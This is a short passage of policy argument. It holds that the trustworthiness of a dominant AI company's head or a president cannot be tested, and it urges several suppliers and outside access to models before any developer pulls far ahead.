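Nobody can run a comparable test of whether the head of a dominant company, or the president who controlled it, would resist the temptation to use its power. Past conduct is a poor guide because no one has held that much power over AI before. This uncertainty is a reason to establish several suppliers and outside access to models before any developer gets far ahead, since a dominant developer would have the motive and the means to block them afterwards.
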